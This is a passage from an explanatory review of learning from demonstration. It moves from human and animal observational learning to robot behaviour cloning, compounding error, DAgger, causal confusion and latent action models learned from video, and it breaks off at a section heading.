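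The rule is useful only when both people want the same thing. If my neighbour always orders fish and I can't stand it, her choices shouldn't raise my opinion of fish. *Neural computations underlying inverse reinforcement learning in the human brain* found that people can infer another person's values and keep them separate from their own. That seems to conflict with Najar's result, but people may infer another person's preferences only when it is worth the effort.

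Charpentier, Iigaya and O’Doherty (2019), in *Neuro-computational account of arbitration between imitation and emulation during human observational learning*, studied how people switch between the two strategies. Participants chose between three slot machines that gave out green, red or blue tokens. Only one colour was worth money at any moment, and the valuable colour changed without warning. Participants didn't know which colour was valuable, but they watched a partner who did. On every turn, one of the machines was out of order.

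The following example uses proportions from the easier version of the task:

| Machine | Green | Red | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 75% | 20% | 5% |
| Y | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| Z | 5% | 75% | 20% |

Suppose Y is out of order and the partner picks X over Z. This choice makes sense only if green is valuable, because Z gives red and blue more often than X does. Next, X is out of order and the partner picks Y over Z, which is also consistent with green being valuable. The observer then chooses between X and Y. An observer who repeats the partner's last choice picks Y and has a 20% chance of getting a green token, while one who has worked out that green is valuable picks X and has a 75% chance.

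Charpentier and colleagues call the first strategy imitation and the second emulation. They use "imitation" more loosely than is usual in psychology, since the observer repeats a choice and doesn't have to copy the form of any movement.

Their arbitration model mixes the two strategies:

P = ω · P_emulate + (1 − ω) · P_imitate

Here each P is the probability of picking a given machine, and ω is the weight on emulation. If emulation gives machine X a probability of 0.9, imitation gives it 0.2, and ω is 0.6, the observer picks X with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62. The weight changes from turn to turn. It rises when the tokens clearly favour one machine, because inference is then more reliable, and falls when the partner's choices are easy to predict.

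The mixture predicted 76.5% of choices by people whose data the researchers had not used to fit it. The best emulation-only model predicted 68.3%, and the best imitation-only model predicted 71.3%. The average weight on emulation was 0.60 when the valuable colour changed often and the machines differed clearly, and 0.47 when the colour was stable and the machines were more alike. A repeat with 30 new participants gave similar results.

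The brain scans were less consistent. The second study again found activity related to emulation, partly in areas people use to think about others' minds, but not the predicted imitation signals. The researchers then tried a simpler model of imitation, in which the observer repeats the partner's most recent available choice, and it fitted the behaviour at least as well. When the partner switched to a different choice, activity increased in premotor and parietal areas that overlap with the human mirror areas. Because the researchers revised the model after seeing the data, that link with mirror areas needs another test.

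People also differ in how they combine observation with their own experience. In *Heterogeneity in strategy use during arbitration between experiential and observational learning* (Charpentier, Wu and colleagues, 2024), participants weighed their own experience against what they saw someone else do. Many shifted between the two as a model of arbitration between them predicted, but others used a fixed mixture or relied on just one.

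### Whom to copy, and what a group gains

Copying helps only if the demonstrator knows what to do. To test whether people take this into account, Najar and colleagues had a computer play the part of the other player. The skilled version picked the better symbol 80% of the time and the unskilled version 20%. People copied the skilled player, while a model that ignored the other player best explained most people's behaviour when that player was unskilled. Participants never saw the other player's results, so the researchers suggest that they judged skill by how often the other player agreed with what they had learned themselves. Still, in the experiment where each person saw only one kind of player, watching the unskilled one lowered the rate of correct choices by about 4 percentage points.

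Judging a demonstrator this way requires the observer to have learned something independently. In 1988, the anthropologist Alan Rogers showed why such learning matters for a whole population. In his model, some individuals learn for themselves, which takes effort, while others copy someone at random without that effort. The environment occasionally changes, which makes old behaviour useless.

Suppose the right behaviour is worth 10 points, learning it alone costs 3, and the environment changes in one generation out of ten. Learners always get 10 − 3 = 7. A copier gets 10 if the environment hasn't changed and the person it copied was right. If q is the share of copiers in the population and p is the probability that a copier is right, then

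p = 0.9 × [(1 − q) + qp]

because learners are always right and copiers are right with probability p. When copiers are rare, p is close to 0.9 and they average 9 points, which is better than learning. Copying therefore spreads. But as it does, copiers increasingly copy one another's outdated behaviour. When they make up about 74% of the population, p has fallen to 0.7 and they average 7 points, the same as the learners. Everyone is now exactly as well off as if copying had never existed. If everyone copied, nobody would discover the new behaviour after a change, and p would fall to zero.

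This result is called Rogers' paradox because people plainly have benefited from copying one another. In 2007, Magnus Enquist and colleagues proposed a solution in which individuals copy first and learn alone only if the copied behaviour doesn't work. Suppose an individual loses 1 point by checking whether it works. If everyone follows this strategy, everyone ends up with the right behaviour, so copying succeeds nine times out of ten and gives 9 points. The rest of the time, the individual loses more points by learning alone and ends up with 6. The average is 8.7, which is more than 7. Copying benefits the group when it saves effort and people still test what they copy.

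Learners can't always check which steps matter, though. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes how people in the Colombian Amazon prepare bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. They scrape, grate and wash it, separate the parts, and leave some of them for two days before baking. Boiling removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate illness, but can leave enough poison to cause harm over years. A cook who dropped the steps that seemed pointless might never connect the illness with the change. In such cases, children are safer copying even the steps that seem useless. Henrich argues that people came to rely on faithful copying because so much of what they inherit is hard to understand.

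Henrich also modelled how skills can improve over generations even though most copies are worse than the original. In his 2004 model, each of N learners tries to copy the most skilled person in the group. A typical copy falls short by an amount α, but copies vary, by an amount β, and a few are better than the original. The average skill then changes each generation by

Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

where ln is the natural logarithm. If α is 5 and β is 1, a group of 50 loses about 0.5 units of skill per generation, while a group of 200 gains about 0.9. The larger group has more chances of a lucky improvement, which everyone then copies.

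Henrich used the model to explain why people in Tasmania seem to have lost some of their tools after rising seas cut them off from mainland Australia. Krist Vaesen and colleagues disputed this in 2016, arguing that the archaeological and anthropological evidence does not show that population size drives such changes. The model assumes that learners can identify the most skilled person and that everyone has access to them. The model shows how imperfect copying could produce cumulative culture, but not that it did so in any particular place.

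### Skills that animals failed to invent

Cumulative culture depends on learning from others what one couldn't easily have discovered alone. Many researchers thought only humans could do this, partly because animals in earlier experiments sometimes solved the task without a demonstrator. Two studies from 2024 used harder tasks.

*Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* used a box that bees had to open in two steps, with sugar only after the second. Bees without a demonstrator failed to open it in up to 24 days. The demonstrators needed a temporary reward for the first step during training. About a third of the untrained bees that foraged with these demonstrators learned both steps without a reward for the first.

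van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, worked with 66 chimpanzees in two groups. To get peanuts, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, hold a drawer open, put the ball in and close the drawer. Nobody solved this in three months, although all the materials were available. The researchers then taught one chimpanzee in each group, and 14 others learned the skill. Its spread followed the pattern of who had watched whom.

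Neither study rules out that the animals could eventually have invented the skill themselves. *Exploring the role of individual learning in animal tool-use* describes an earlier experiment in which some chimpanzees without a trained demonstrator eventually discovered a complete technique that the researchers had expected to be too hard. The two studies also don't show what the observers copied. A bee could learn that the first tab matters, or a chimpanzee could learn that the ball belongs in the drawer, without copying anyone's movements.

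*Naïve, adult, captive chimpanzees do not socially learn how to make and use sharp stone tools* reports that four chimpanzees saw increasingly complete demonstrations of how to make and use sharp stone flakes, and none of them learned it. Four adults are too few to represent a species. But striking a flake from a stone takes a precise angle and amount of force, whereas putting a ball in a drawer mostly requires knowing what to do. Watching may be much less useful for learning skills that require such precision.

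### How much skill watching gives

Young wild chimpanzees have plenty of opportunity to watch others crack nuts with stones, but adults rarely correct them. They still need a lot of practice, and *Demonstration and Pantomime* reports that they can take up to four years to become proficient.

People can learn something about forces by watching. Andrew Mattar and Paul Gribble tested this in *Motor Learning by Observing* (2005). Participants held the handle of a robot arm and reached for targets while the robot pushed their hand sideways, with more force the faster the hand moved. The push bends the hand's path at first, but with practice people learn to push back by the right amount and the path straightens.

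Participants who watched a video of another person learning the task before trying it did better than those who had watched similar movements without any learning. Those who had watched someone adapt to a different set of forces did worse, as if they had prepared for the wrong forces. The video could show only the path of the hand, but viewers could get some information about the forces from the way the path bent and gradually straightened.

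The benefit didn't seem to come from a conscious strategy, since it persisted when participants did mental arithmetic while watching. It shrank when they moved their own arms in an unrelated way, which suggests that learning from the video used parts of the brain that plan and control movement. This fits the evidence that mirror areas contribute to imitation, although the experiment didn't measure neural activity. The participants were also adults adjusting a familiar reaching movement rather than learning a new one.

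*Easier Seen Than Done* (2018), by Michael Kardas and Ed O'Brien, reports six experiments with 2,225 people. Some participants watched a short video of a skill many times, while others saw it once or not at all. The more people watched, the more confident they became that they could do it themselves. But repeated viewing did not make them better at throwing darts, doing the moonwalk or playing a computer game.

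Extensive watching helped the viewers keep track of the steps but didn't give them the feel of performing them. In the last experiment, people watched a video of juggling and then briefly held the pins without throwing them, which was enough to reduce their overconfidence.

The content of the videos may explain part of the difference between the two studies. Kardas and O'Brien showed skilled performances with almost no errors, while Mattar and Gribble showed a beginner whose errors revealed what the robot was doing and whose corrections showed how to respond. Mattar and Gribble's control group saw similar movements without the learning and benefited less. This explanation remains a guess, because nobody compared these types of video for darts or the moonwalk, and the skills differ in other ways.

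In 1971, Bandura wrote that people usually get a rough version of a new skill from watching others, then refine it using feedback from their own attempts. He pointed out that refining is especially hard in golf or swimming, where learners can't see most of their own movements and have to rely on vague sensations or comments from onlookers.

Practice can also change what a person sees. In 2005 Jessica Sommerville, Amanda Woodward and Amy Needham gave Velcro-covered mittens to three-month-olds, who are too young to grasp objects reliably. Toys stuck to the mittens when the infants swiped at them. The infants also watched an adult reach repeatedly for one of two toys. After the researchers swapped the toys' positions, the adult sometimes reached for the same toy in its new place and sometimes for the other toy, which was now in the old place.

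Infants who had used the mittens before watching looked longer when the adult reached for the other toy. Babies tend to look longer at things that surprise them, so these infants had apparently expected the adult to want the same toy. Infants who watched first and used the mittens afterwards showed no such difference. In 2014 Sarah Gerson and Woodward compared infants who used the mittens with infants who only watched someone else use them, and found the effect only in the first group. Looking times are an indirect measure, and older infants and adults can understand the goals of many acts they have never performed. Still, a few minutes of picking up toys seems to have helped these babies understand another person's reach more than watching alone did.

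## Copying recorded actions, and why errors grow

People need practice to refine a skill they have watched. Basic behaviour cloning leaves out that practice, so the network learns nothing from the results of its own attempts.

### How behaviour cloning works

For each recorded pair (s, a), the loss −log π(a|s) is 0.69 if the network gives the demonstrator's action a probability of 0.5, and 0.01 if it gives that action 0.99. The training program goes through all the pairs many times to lower the loss.

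At deployment, the network receives the current observation and outputs an action. The robot carries it out, and the result becomes the next observation, so a bad action affects the observations that follow. This did not happen during training, because each observation came from the demonstrator's run regardless of what the network had predicted.

The best-known early example is ALVINN, a network that steered a van at Carnegie Mellon University. Pomerleau (1988), in *ALVINN*, described a version that used images from a camera and a laser range finder and was trained on simulated roads. In a follow-up, *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, he trained the network on a human driver instead. It was tiny by today's standards, with a 30-by-32-pixel input image, five units in the middle and 30 output units for different steering directions. After about five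 minutes of training on a person driving at 4 miles per hour, it could steer the van at up to 20 miles per hour, including on stretches of road that weren't in its training data.

Pomerleau noticed that a good driver stays in the middle of the road, so the recordings contain no examples of steering back to it. He shifted each camera image left or right in software, by up to 1.75 metres, and calculated how the driver should steer from each new position. This gave 14 extra examples per image. The method worked because road geometry is simple enough to calculate the correct steering, but nobody has a similar formula for handling a slipping jar lid.

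Behaviour cloning is still the starting point for most robot training. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, describe a vision-language-action model from the company Physical Intelligence that first trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, covering many tasks and several kinds of robot. It outputs joint angles and gripper commands 50 times a second. Part of its loss is the familiar −log π. For the joint angles, whose exact probability is hard to calculate, the developers use a substitute called flow matching. During training, the program mixes the demonstrator's action a with random noise z,

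x = ηa + (1 − η)z

where η is between 0 and 1, and the network learns to predict z − a, the difference between the noise and the action. To act, the network starts from pure noise and removes the predicted difference in small steps until an action is left.

This helps when there are several good ways to do something. If half the demonstrators reach around a cup on the left and half on the right, a network that minimises its average squared error will average the two paths and hit the cup, but one that starts from random noise can go around either side.

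### How one mistake becomes many

Suppose a cloned policy has a probability ε of making a mistake at each step, and that a mistake takes it into a situation the recordings don't cover, such as a gripper that has slid off the lid. Suppose also that it never finds its way back. It is still on track at step t only if it got all t steps right, so

P(off track at step t) = 1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ

Adding this up over a task of T steps gives the expected number of steps off track:

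Σₜ [1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ] = T − ((1 − ε)/ε) · [1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ]

For ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the expected loss is about 37 steps. A policy that recovered immediately from each mistake would lose only Tε = 1 step on average.

| Length of task (ε = 0.01) | Steps off track, no recovery | Steps off track, immediate recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 100 steps | 37 | 1 |
| 200 steps | 114 | 2 |
| 1,000 steps | 901 | 10 |

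If the learner cannot recover from an error, doubling the task from 100 to 200 steps triples the number of steps it spends off track. This problem is called compounding error. For a task of T steps with probability ε of an error at each step, the expected number of steps off track is roughly T²ε/2 while Tε is small. In that range, it grows with the square of the task's length.

Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved a general limit of this kind in 2010. As Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state it, if each step costs between 0 and 1, then

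C(π) ≤ C(demonstrator) + T²ε

where C is the expected total cost and ε is the policy's average error rate in the situations the demonstrator encountered. With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the extra cost could be as high as 100, well above the 37 in the example. The limit is higher because it also covers policies whose mistakes come early. A policy that always gets the first step wrong but would get the other 99 right has an average error rate of exactly 0.01. If it can't recover, it spends all 100 steps off track.

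The low error rate in such a case is accurate, but only for the situations the demonstrator encountered. An engineer who tests a network only on held-out parts of the recordings can therefore get an excellent score for a robot that fails almost every time.

### Correcting the learner's own mistakes

Ross and colleagues proposed an algorithm called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", that collects the missing examples:

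1. The demonstrator does the task, and a first policy trains on the recording.
2. The policy does the task itself, mistakes included, while a computer records the situations it gets into.
3. The demonstrator labels each of those situations with the action they would have taken there.
4. The new pairs join all the earlier ones, and the policy trains again on the whole collection.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, and the engineers keep the policy that does best in testing.

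In early rounds, the demonstrator can share control so that the policy doesn't spend all its time in situations a better policy would never reach.

DAgger is similar to tennis coaching. Watching a coach hit perfect shots doesn't teach a pupil what to do when she is off balance and late to the ball, so the coach has to watch her play and correct what she does from there. DAgger requires more feedback than most coaches give, though, because the demonstrator has to label every situation and not just the obvious mistakes.

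Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game in which a kart could fall off the track. A person demonstrated the steering, and the learner steered by applying a simple formula to a 25-by-19-pixel image. With behaviour cloning, more demonstration laps made no difference because the laps were nearly identical. With DAgger and one lap of data per round, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds.

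In a version of Super Mario Bros., the cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles. Its demonstrator, a planning program, always jumped well before reaching them, so there were no examples of what to do right next to one. DAgger collected those examples, and Mario got much further. DAgger helped less in a second test, reading handwritten words, where the only effect of a mistake was to give the program a wrong letter as a clue to the next. Accuracy there rose from 83.6% to 85.5%. That fits the explanation that the method's benefit comes from situations the learner creates.

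The theory also shows the limits of DAgger. Let u be the most that a single mistake can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. After enough rounds, the extra cost is at most about uTε, where ε is now the error rate over all the situations collected. If the demonstrator can fix any mistake in a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows in proportion to T. If the mistake is dropping a glass jar, no later action can undo it, so u can be large. The new ε may also be higher than the old one, because the policy has to handle a wider range of situations.

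### When longer tasks aren't harder

The table above assumes that ε stays the same as the task gets longer. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that this can be too pessimistic, since a longer demonstration also contains more examples. They prove that training with −log π can limit the chance of departing from the demonstrator anywhere in the whole run. If doubling the task to 200 steps also halves ε to 0.005, the expected time off track is 74 steps, the same 37% of the task as before.

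Their result for a demonstrator who always does the same thing in the same situation is that the policy falls short of the demonstrator's reward by at most about

R · log|Π| / n

where R is the highest possible total reward, |Π| is the number of policies the learner could choose from and n is the number of demonstrations. The length of the task doesn't appear. If the robot can earn up to 1 point per step, R equals T and the shortfall grows in proportion to T, whereas the older analysis gave T².

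The result requires that the learner can represent the demonstrator's policy exactly and that it uses the same network at every step, because learning a separate policy for each step brings back the extra factor of T. If the demonstrator's choices vary at random, the T² growth can also return unless mistakes are easy to recover from.

Under these conditions, Foster and colleagues also prove that asking the demonstrator for corrections can't improve the guarantee in general. This seems to conflict with the kart experiment, but the learner there was a simple formula that probably couldn't reproduce a person's steering exactly. Foster and colleagues expect corrections to help in practice and think existing theory is too coarse to explain why. In their tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the shortfall did not grow with the length of the task. The demonstrators were networks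 trained by reinforcement learning, which another network can copy more easily than it can copy a person.

### Why continuous movement is harder

A language model can pick exactly the token the writer used because it chooses from a fixed list, but a robot that outputs a joint angle will almost never match the demonstrator's angle exactly. It therefore matters whether these small differences grow.

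Suppose each step multiplies the robot's distance from the demonstrator's path by k. A deviation of 1 millimetre soon disappears if k is 0.9, but grows to nearly 14 metres in 100 steps if k is 1.1.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that errors can grow exponentially even in stable systems, where deviations die out if nobody interferes, and not only in unstable ones, like a broom balanced on a hand. Their proof uses two possible systems, each with its own demonstrator. Each demonstrator's reactions keep their own system stable but would make the other one unstable. The learner can't work out from the demonstrations which system it is in. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it wouldn't imitate either demonstrator. However the learner reacts, its corrections make things worse in one of the two systems.

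The result applies to any method that learns only from demonstrations and produces a policy that responds smoothly to the current situation, provided any random noise in the policy doesn't depend on the situation. In a simulation of such a system, the errors of ordinary behaviour cloning kept growing. Doing nothing or sending random commands caused larger errors at first, but those errors didn't build up, so both eventually did better than every learned policy.

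This is a worst case the researchers constructed. The simulated walker in Foster's tests also had continuous movements but showed no such growth. Simchowitz and colleagues also show that plain behaviour cloning works if the demonstrations cover a wide enough spread of situations and the demonstrator keeps the system stable. ALVINN's shifted images provided that kind of spread for driving. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no method can avoid exponential error growth from demonstrations alone if the system is unstable to begin with.

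### Predicting several actions at once

Many current robot policies use action chunking, predicting a short sequence of actions and carrying out several before taking a new observation. In the simulation by Simchowitz and colleagues, a policy that generated its actions from noise drifted less than ordinary behaviour cloning, and carrying out chunks of 4 or 8 actions reduced the drift further. Chunking probably helps because the robot can't overreact to its own small deviations during a chunk. In a stable system, those deviations have time to shrink before the policy responds again.

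Chunking also reduces the number of decisions. In the 100-step example, a policy that commits to ten actions at a time makes only ten. If each decision still had a 1% chance of being wrong, the expected time off track would fall from 37 steps to about 5. But ten actions are harder to predict than one. If the chance of a mistake rose to 10% per chunk, the expected time off track would be about 41 steps, slightly worse than without chunking.

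The drawback is that the robot reacts more slowly. If it commits to a full second of movement, it can keep turning its gripper for most of that second after the lid has slipped.

### Learning the wrong cue

A cloned policy can also fail because it relies on the wrong part of its input. de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, found that giving a policy more information can make it perform worse. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) explains the standard example, a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network that can see the dashboard may learn to brake when the light is on, although the light is an effect of braking, not a reason to brake.

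Suppose the driver in the recordings brakes for 50 frames at a time, and the dashboard light comes on one frame after the driver presses the pedal. The rule "brake if the light is on" is right in 49 of those 50 frames. But when a network using this rule drives the car, the light stays off until the network brakes, and the network doesn't brake until the light comes on, so the car will hit whatever is in front of it. If the dashboard had been hidden from the network's input during training, the network would have had to learn to brake based on the road ahead.

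*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists similar failures. Driving policies that receive the car's speed as input learn that a stopped car stays stopped. Policies that are given their recent history learn to repeat their last action. Some robot policies tie their actions to the camera's viewpoint and ignore the instruction. Each of these problems has needed its own fix so far, and nobody has shown that a fix for one works for another.

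Researchers disagree about the cause. Some think the real problem is compounding error, since the policy's own actions lead it into situations the recordings don't cover. The brake light example fits both explanations, because the network learned the wrong rule, but the rule only does harm once the network's own behaviour determines whether the light is on.

As a remedy, de Haan and colleagues propose testing which inputs matter, either by letting the policy act or by asking the demonstrator about selected situations. DAgger can help for the same reason. When the demonstrator labels a frame "brake" because a pedestrian is in the road, even though the light is off, the network can no longer rely on the light.

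### When the demonstrator knows more

In the brake-light example, the network could have used the right cue because its input showed the road, but sometimes the input doesn't contain the right cue. *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (2021) describes earlier work showing that when the demonstrator and the learner have different senses, copying the demonstrator does not guarantee good results.

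Suppose a person teaches a robot to open jars that all look the same. Half the jars have tight lids that need a firm grip, and the other half are made of thin plastic that a firm grip would crush. The person prepared the jars and knows which is which, so every demonstration is perfect. The robot can't tell the jars apart, and it sees a firm grip in half the demonstrations and a gentle grip in the other half. It minimizes its loss by giving each grip a probability of 0.5, so it picks the wrong grip for half the jars, no matter how many demonstrations it sees.

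A robot that doesn't know which jar it has should start gently and grip harder if the lid doesn't move. The person already knew which jar they had and never needed to do this, so the data contains no examples of it.

Giving the policy a memory of its own actions can cause another problem, which Pedro Ortega and colleagues called a delusion in 2021. In the recordings, the demonstrator used a gentle grip only when the lid was loose. A robot that happens to start with a gentle grip may treat that grip as evidence that the lid is loose, and keep gripping gently even though the lid doesn't move. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) describes Ortega's model in terms of a hidden variable (here, how tight the lid is) that affects both the demonstrator's actions and what the learner sees.

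Corrections can solve this problem only if the robot's sensors eventually pick up the missing information. When the robot twists gently and the lid stays put, the person labels that situation "grip harder", and the policy learns to treat a lid that doesn't move as a tight one.

### Adding corrections and practice to a cloned skill

Labelling thousands of recorded situations is awkward for a person, who has to give commands without seeing their effect. Robot developers therefore often use a variant called human-gated DAgger. An operator watches the robot work, takes over when it is about to fail and hands control back afterwards. The recording shows how to recover from the robot's own mistakes.

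Amin and colleagues use such corrections but argue that they aren't enough. Taking over is disruptive, operators do it inconsistently, and it doesn't teach the robot finer points such as working faster. They therefore add reinforcement learning. A second network estimates how many steps remain until the task is done. Actions that improve this estimate by more than a set amount are labeled "positive" in the training data, and others are labeled "negative". Human corrections always count as positive. The policy learns from all the examples, and at deployment the engineers give it the "positive" label as an input so that it produces actions of that kind.

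On the hardest tasks, making espresso and folding varied laundry, this roughly halved the failure rate and more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour. The robot succeeded more than 90% of the time on every main task except varied laundry. In a separate test with a strict standard for folding a T-shirt, it reached a 97% success rate without human corrections.

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (Chao Yu, Shu'ang Yu and colleagues, 2026) makes the contribution of each stage easier to see. The researchers started with π0 and trained a separate policy for each of five tasks, in three stages. The first was ordinary behaviour cloning. In the second, operators supervised several robots and took over when necessary. The policy trained only on the parts where the operator was in control, excluding the first moments of each takeover, when operators tend to hesitate or move abruptly.

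In the third stage, the robots practised without corrections, and people only marked each attempt as a success or failure and reset the scene. After a failure, the system took up to three seconds of recording from just before it, searched for similar moments in any robot's successful attempts, and trained the policy more often on what those robots had done. The policy was still copying recorded actions, but these now came from other robots.

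The researchers tested each policy 120 times on two robots that had not supplied any training data:

| Task | Demonstrations only | After human corrections | After practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 35.8% | 98.3% | 99.2% |
| Folding a T-shirt | 65.0% | 85.8% | 98.3% |
| Charging a phone | 15.8% | 60.0% | 97.5% |
| Assembling a stool | 63.3% | 81.7% | 93.3% |
| Packing a phone | 1.7% | 79.2% | 98.3% |
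| Average | 36.3% | 81.0% | 97.3% |

Packing a phone has ten stages and takes two to three minutes, and it had the lowest success rate after behaviour cloning alone. This is expected if errors compound, although the task may also be harder in other ways. The corrections also added data, and the researchers didn't compare them with the same amount of extra ordinary demonstrations, so some of the improvement may come from the extra data alone.

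Corrections can also make a policy worse. When they came from a single robot, the success rate for assembling the stool fell from 63.3% to 1.7%, and for charging the phone from 15.8% to 0.8%. Yu and colleagues suggest that the policy had adapted too closely to one robot's surroundings and one operator's habits. Corrections from four robots raised the two rates to 80.0% and 59.2%.

After practice, the policies did better than people controlling the same kind of robot remotely, who succeeded about 81% of the time on average. On the phone-packing task, the best of the six operators succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts and the worst in 5. A policy that copies every attempt also learns from the bad ones, but the third stage copied only attempts that had worked.

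The training took a lot of equipment and people. Training the final policy for packing phones used 96 robots, which made 9,834 attempts in a single day. With only eight robots, practice lowered the success rate from 79.2% to 70.8%, possibly because there were too few successful attempts to match the variety of failures.

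## Learning from video when the actions are missing

Ordinary video shows a situation s and the next situation s′, but not the action a that led from one to the other, so we cannot compute the cloning loss −log π(a|s). Learning from such video is the form of machine learning from demonstration that is closest to a child watching an adult open a jar.

Engineers have four main ways to use video that doesn't record actions. They can infer the missing actions, train a network to learn its own codes for them, train a network to predict what happens next and connect it to actions later, or reward a robot for reaching the situations in the video. All four still require some experience that connects actions with their effects, but they differ in how much they require and when they use it.

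### Inferring the actions

An inverse dynamics model estimates p(a|s, s′), the probability that action a turned state s into state s′. It trains on a small set of recordings that include the actions, then labels the rest of the video with actions. A policy can then learn from the labelled video by ordinary behaviour cloning.

In the best-known example, OpenAI's *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) trained a network to play Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and make tools. They paid people to play and recorded 1,962 hours of video along with every keypress and mouse movement. They also found about 270,000 hours of video online and kept roughly 70,000, mainly by removing other game modes and footage with logos or the player's face on screen. On recordings held back for testing, the inverse dynamics model identified 90.6% of keypresses correctly.

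Labelling a video is easier than playing the game because the model can look ahead. For a clip of T frames, the two networks estimate

policy: π(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ)

inverse dynamics model: p(aₜ | o₁, …, o_T)

where oₜ is the frame at time t. If a block of wood disappears in the next frame, the player was probably hitting it. The policy has to predict the blow before it lands, which means guessing what the player wants. The inverse dynamics model was about a hundred times more data-efficient than behaviour cloning on the same recordings. Baker and colleagues found little benefit beyond about 100 hours of labelled play, and estimate that the labelled data the method needs would cost about $2,000.

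The cloned policy learned to chop down trees and turn the wood into planks, but it made only 0.19 crafting tables per hour, compared with 5.44 for the paid players. After more cloning on recordings of people building a house, it also made stone tools.

The team then used RL, with rewards for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe. A network that started from scratch got almost no reward. Collecting one log takes 60 attack commands in a row, and a player who tossed a coin each time to decide whether to attack would manage that about once in 10¹⁸ tries. Cloning supplied behaviour that RL could reward. A network that started from the cloned policy, after extra training on videos of the early game, made an iron pickaxe in more than 80% of ten-minute games and a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. People given the same goal made an iron pickaxe 57% of the time and a diamond pickaxe 12% of the time.

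Minecraft suits this method unusually well because the policy uses the same keyboard and mouse controls as every player, so there is no correspondence problem. In robotics, a model trained on a robot's own recordings may not recognise the same movement when a human hand makes it. It also can't recover anything the frames don't show, such as how hard the hand is gripping.

### Inventing a code for the change

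Latent action models start without any labels. An encoder receives two successive frames, o and o′, and produces a short code z, the latent action. A decoder receives the first frame and the code, and has to predict the second frame:

z = f(o, o′)

ô′ = g(o, z)

loss = ‖o′ − ô′‖²

Here ô′ is the predicted frame, and the loss is the sum of the squared differences between it and the real frame. The encoder's input includes the frame that the decoder must predict, so developers limit how much information z can hold. Otherwise the encoder could pass the whole frame to the decoder.

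Suppose the jar's lid has a red dot that moves from twelve o'clock in the first frame to eleven in the second. The decoder already has the first frame, which shows the jar, the hand and the table, so the code only needs to describe what changed. If there are eight possible codes, the encoder may end up using code 5 whenever a hand turns something anticlockwise, even though nobody assigned the code that meaning.

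*Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors* (Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues, 2025) describes two more stages that turn the codes into behaviour. First, a policy learns to predict the code from the current frame, without seeing the next one. It might learn that a hand resting on a closed lid calls for code 5. Then another network learns from a small set of recordings with real actions to translate code 5 into a command for the robot's wrist.

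This approach is attractive because any video can supply training data for the first two stages. *JoyAI-RA 0.5* (2026), from the Chinese company JD, describes a robot model trained on more than 53,000 hours of human video, 11,000 hours of simulation and 8,000 hours of robot recordings. When software can't track the hands in a clip reliably, the developers still use the clip to learn latent actions. The robot's scores kept rising as the developers added human video. But clips with good hand tracking also provided explicit movements to copy, so the rise doesn't show how much the latent actions contributed.

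### What the codes contain

The loss rewards the encoder for describing whatever changed, whether or not the demonstrator caused it. Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It*, write the change between frames as

o′ − o = q + ε

where q is the effect of the action and ε is everything else, such as a person walking past or the camera moving. The decoder can't know about new events in the background unless the code tells it, so a code that ignores them gives worse predictions. Lee and colleagues report that codes learned from egocentric video tend to describe camera motion.

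The code can leave out the action when something else in the video changes more. Suppose turning the lid changes the picture by +1 or −1, the background independently changes it by +3 or −3, and the code has room for only one of these changes. Training favours the background, because leaving it out gives an average squared error of 9, while leaving out the lid gives an error of only 1. *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?* (Zhang, Pearce and colleagues, 2025) connects a simplified version of these models to principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the directions in which data vary most, and in a video the largest variation need not come from the demonstrator.

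Lee and colleagues tested for this in LAPA, an existing latent action model, using robot videos and edited copies in which a different robot made the same movement. They gave the encoder a first frame with robot A and a next frame with robot B, then gave the decoder the first frame and the resulting code. If the code had held only the movement, the decoder would have drawn robot A in its new position. The image looked like robot B instead, so the code had carried the robot's appearance along with its movement. Compared with a normal prediction for each robot, the image matched robot A's real next frame 7.3 decibels worse and robot B's only 1.9 decibels worse, on a standard scale of image similarity.

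That seems to conflict with a result from Garrido, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild*. They joined the beginning of one video to the end of another, creating an abrupt scene change, and their models' prediction errors at least doubled. This suggests that the codes didn't contain whole frames, because the models would then have predicted the new scene as easily as any other. The two results are compatible if a code can hold some details of the next frame without holding all of it. The models also differed in what they predicted, since LAPA predicts pixels and the models from Garrido's team predicted the more abstract output of a frozen video network.

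Garrido and colleagues trained on ordinary online videos, which don't share a common body that the codes could describe. The codes came to represent movement at a particular place in the picture. When the researchers took the codes from a video of a man walking to the left and applied them to a video of a flying ball, the ball stopped and began moving left. In a video of two people, only the one nearest to the man's original position started to walk. The codes therefore transfer easily between very different objects. But a code for leftward movement at one place in the picture gives a robot little information about which joints to bend, and its meaning for the robot changes when the camera moves.

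### Repairing the codes with a few labels

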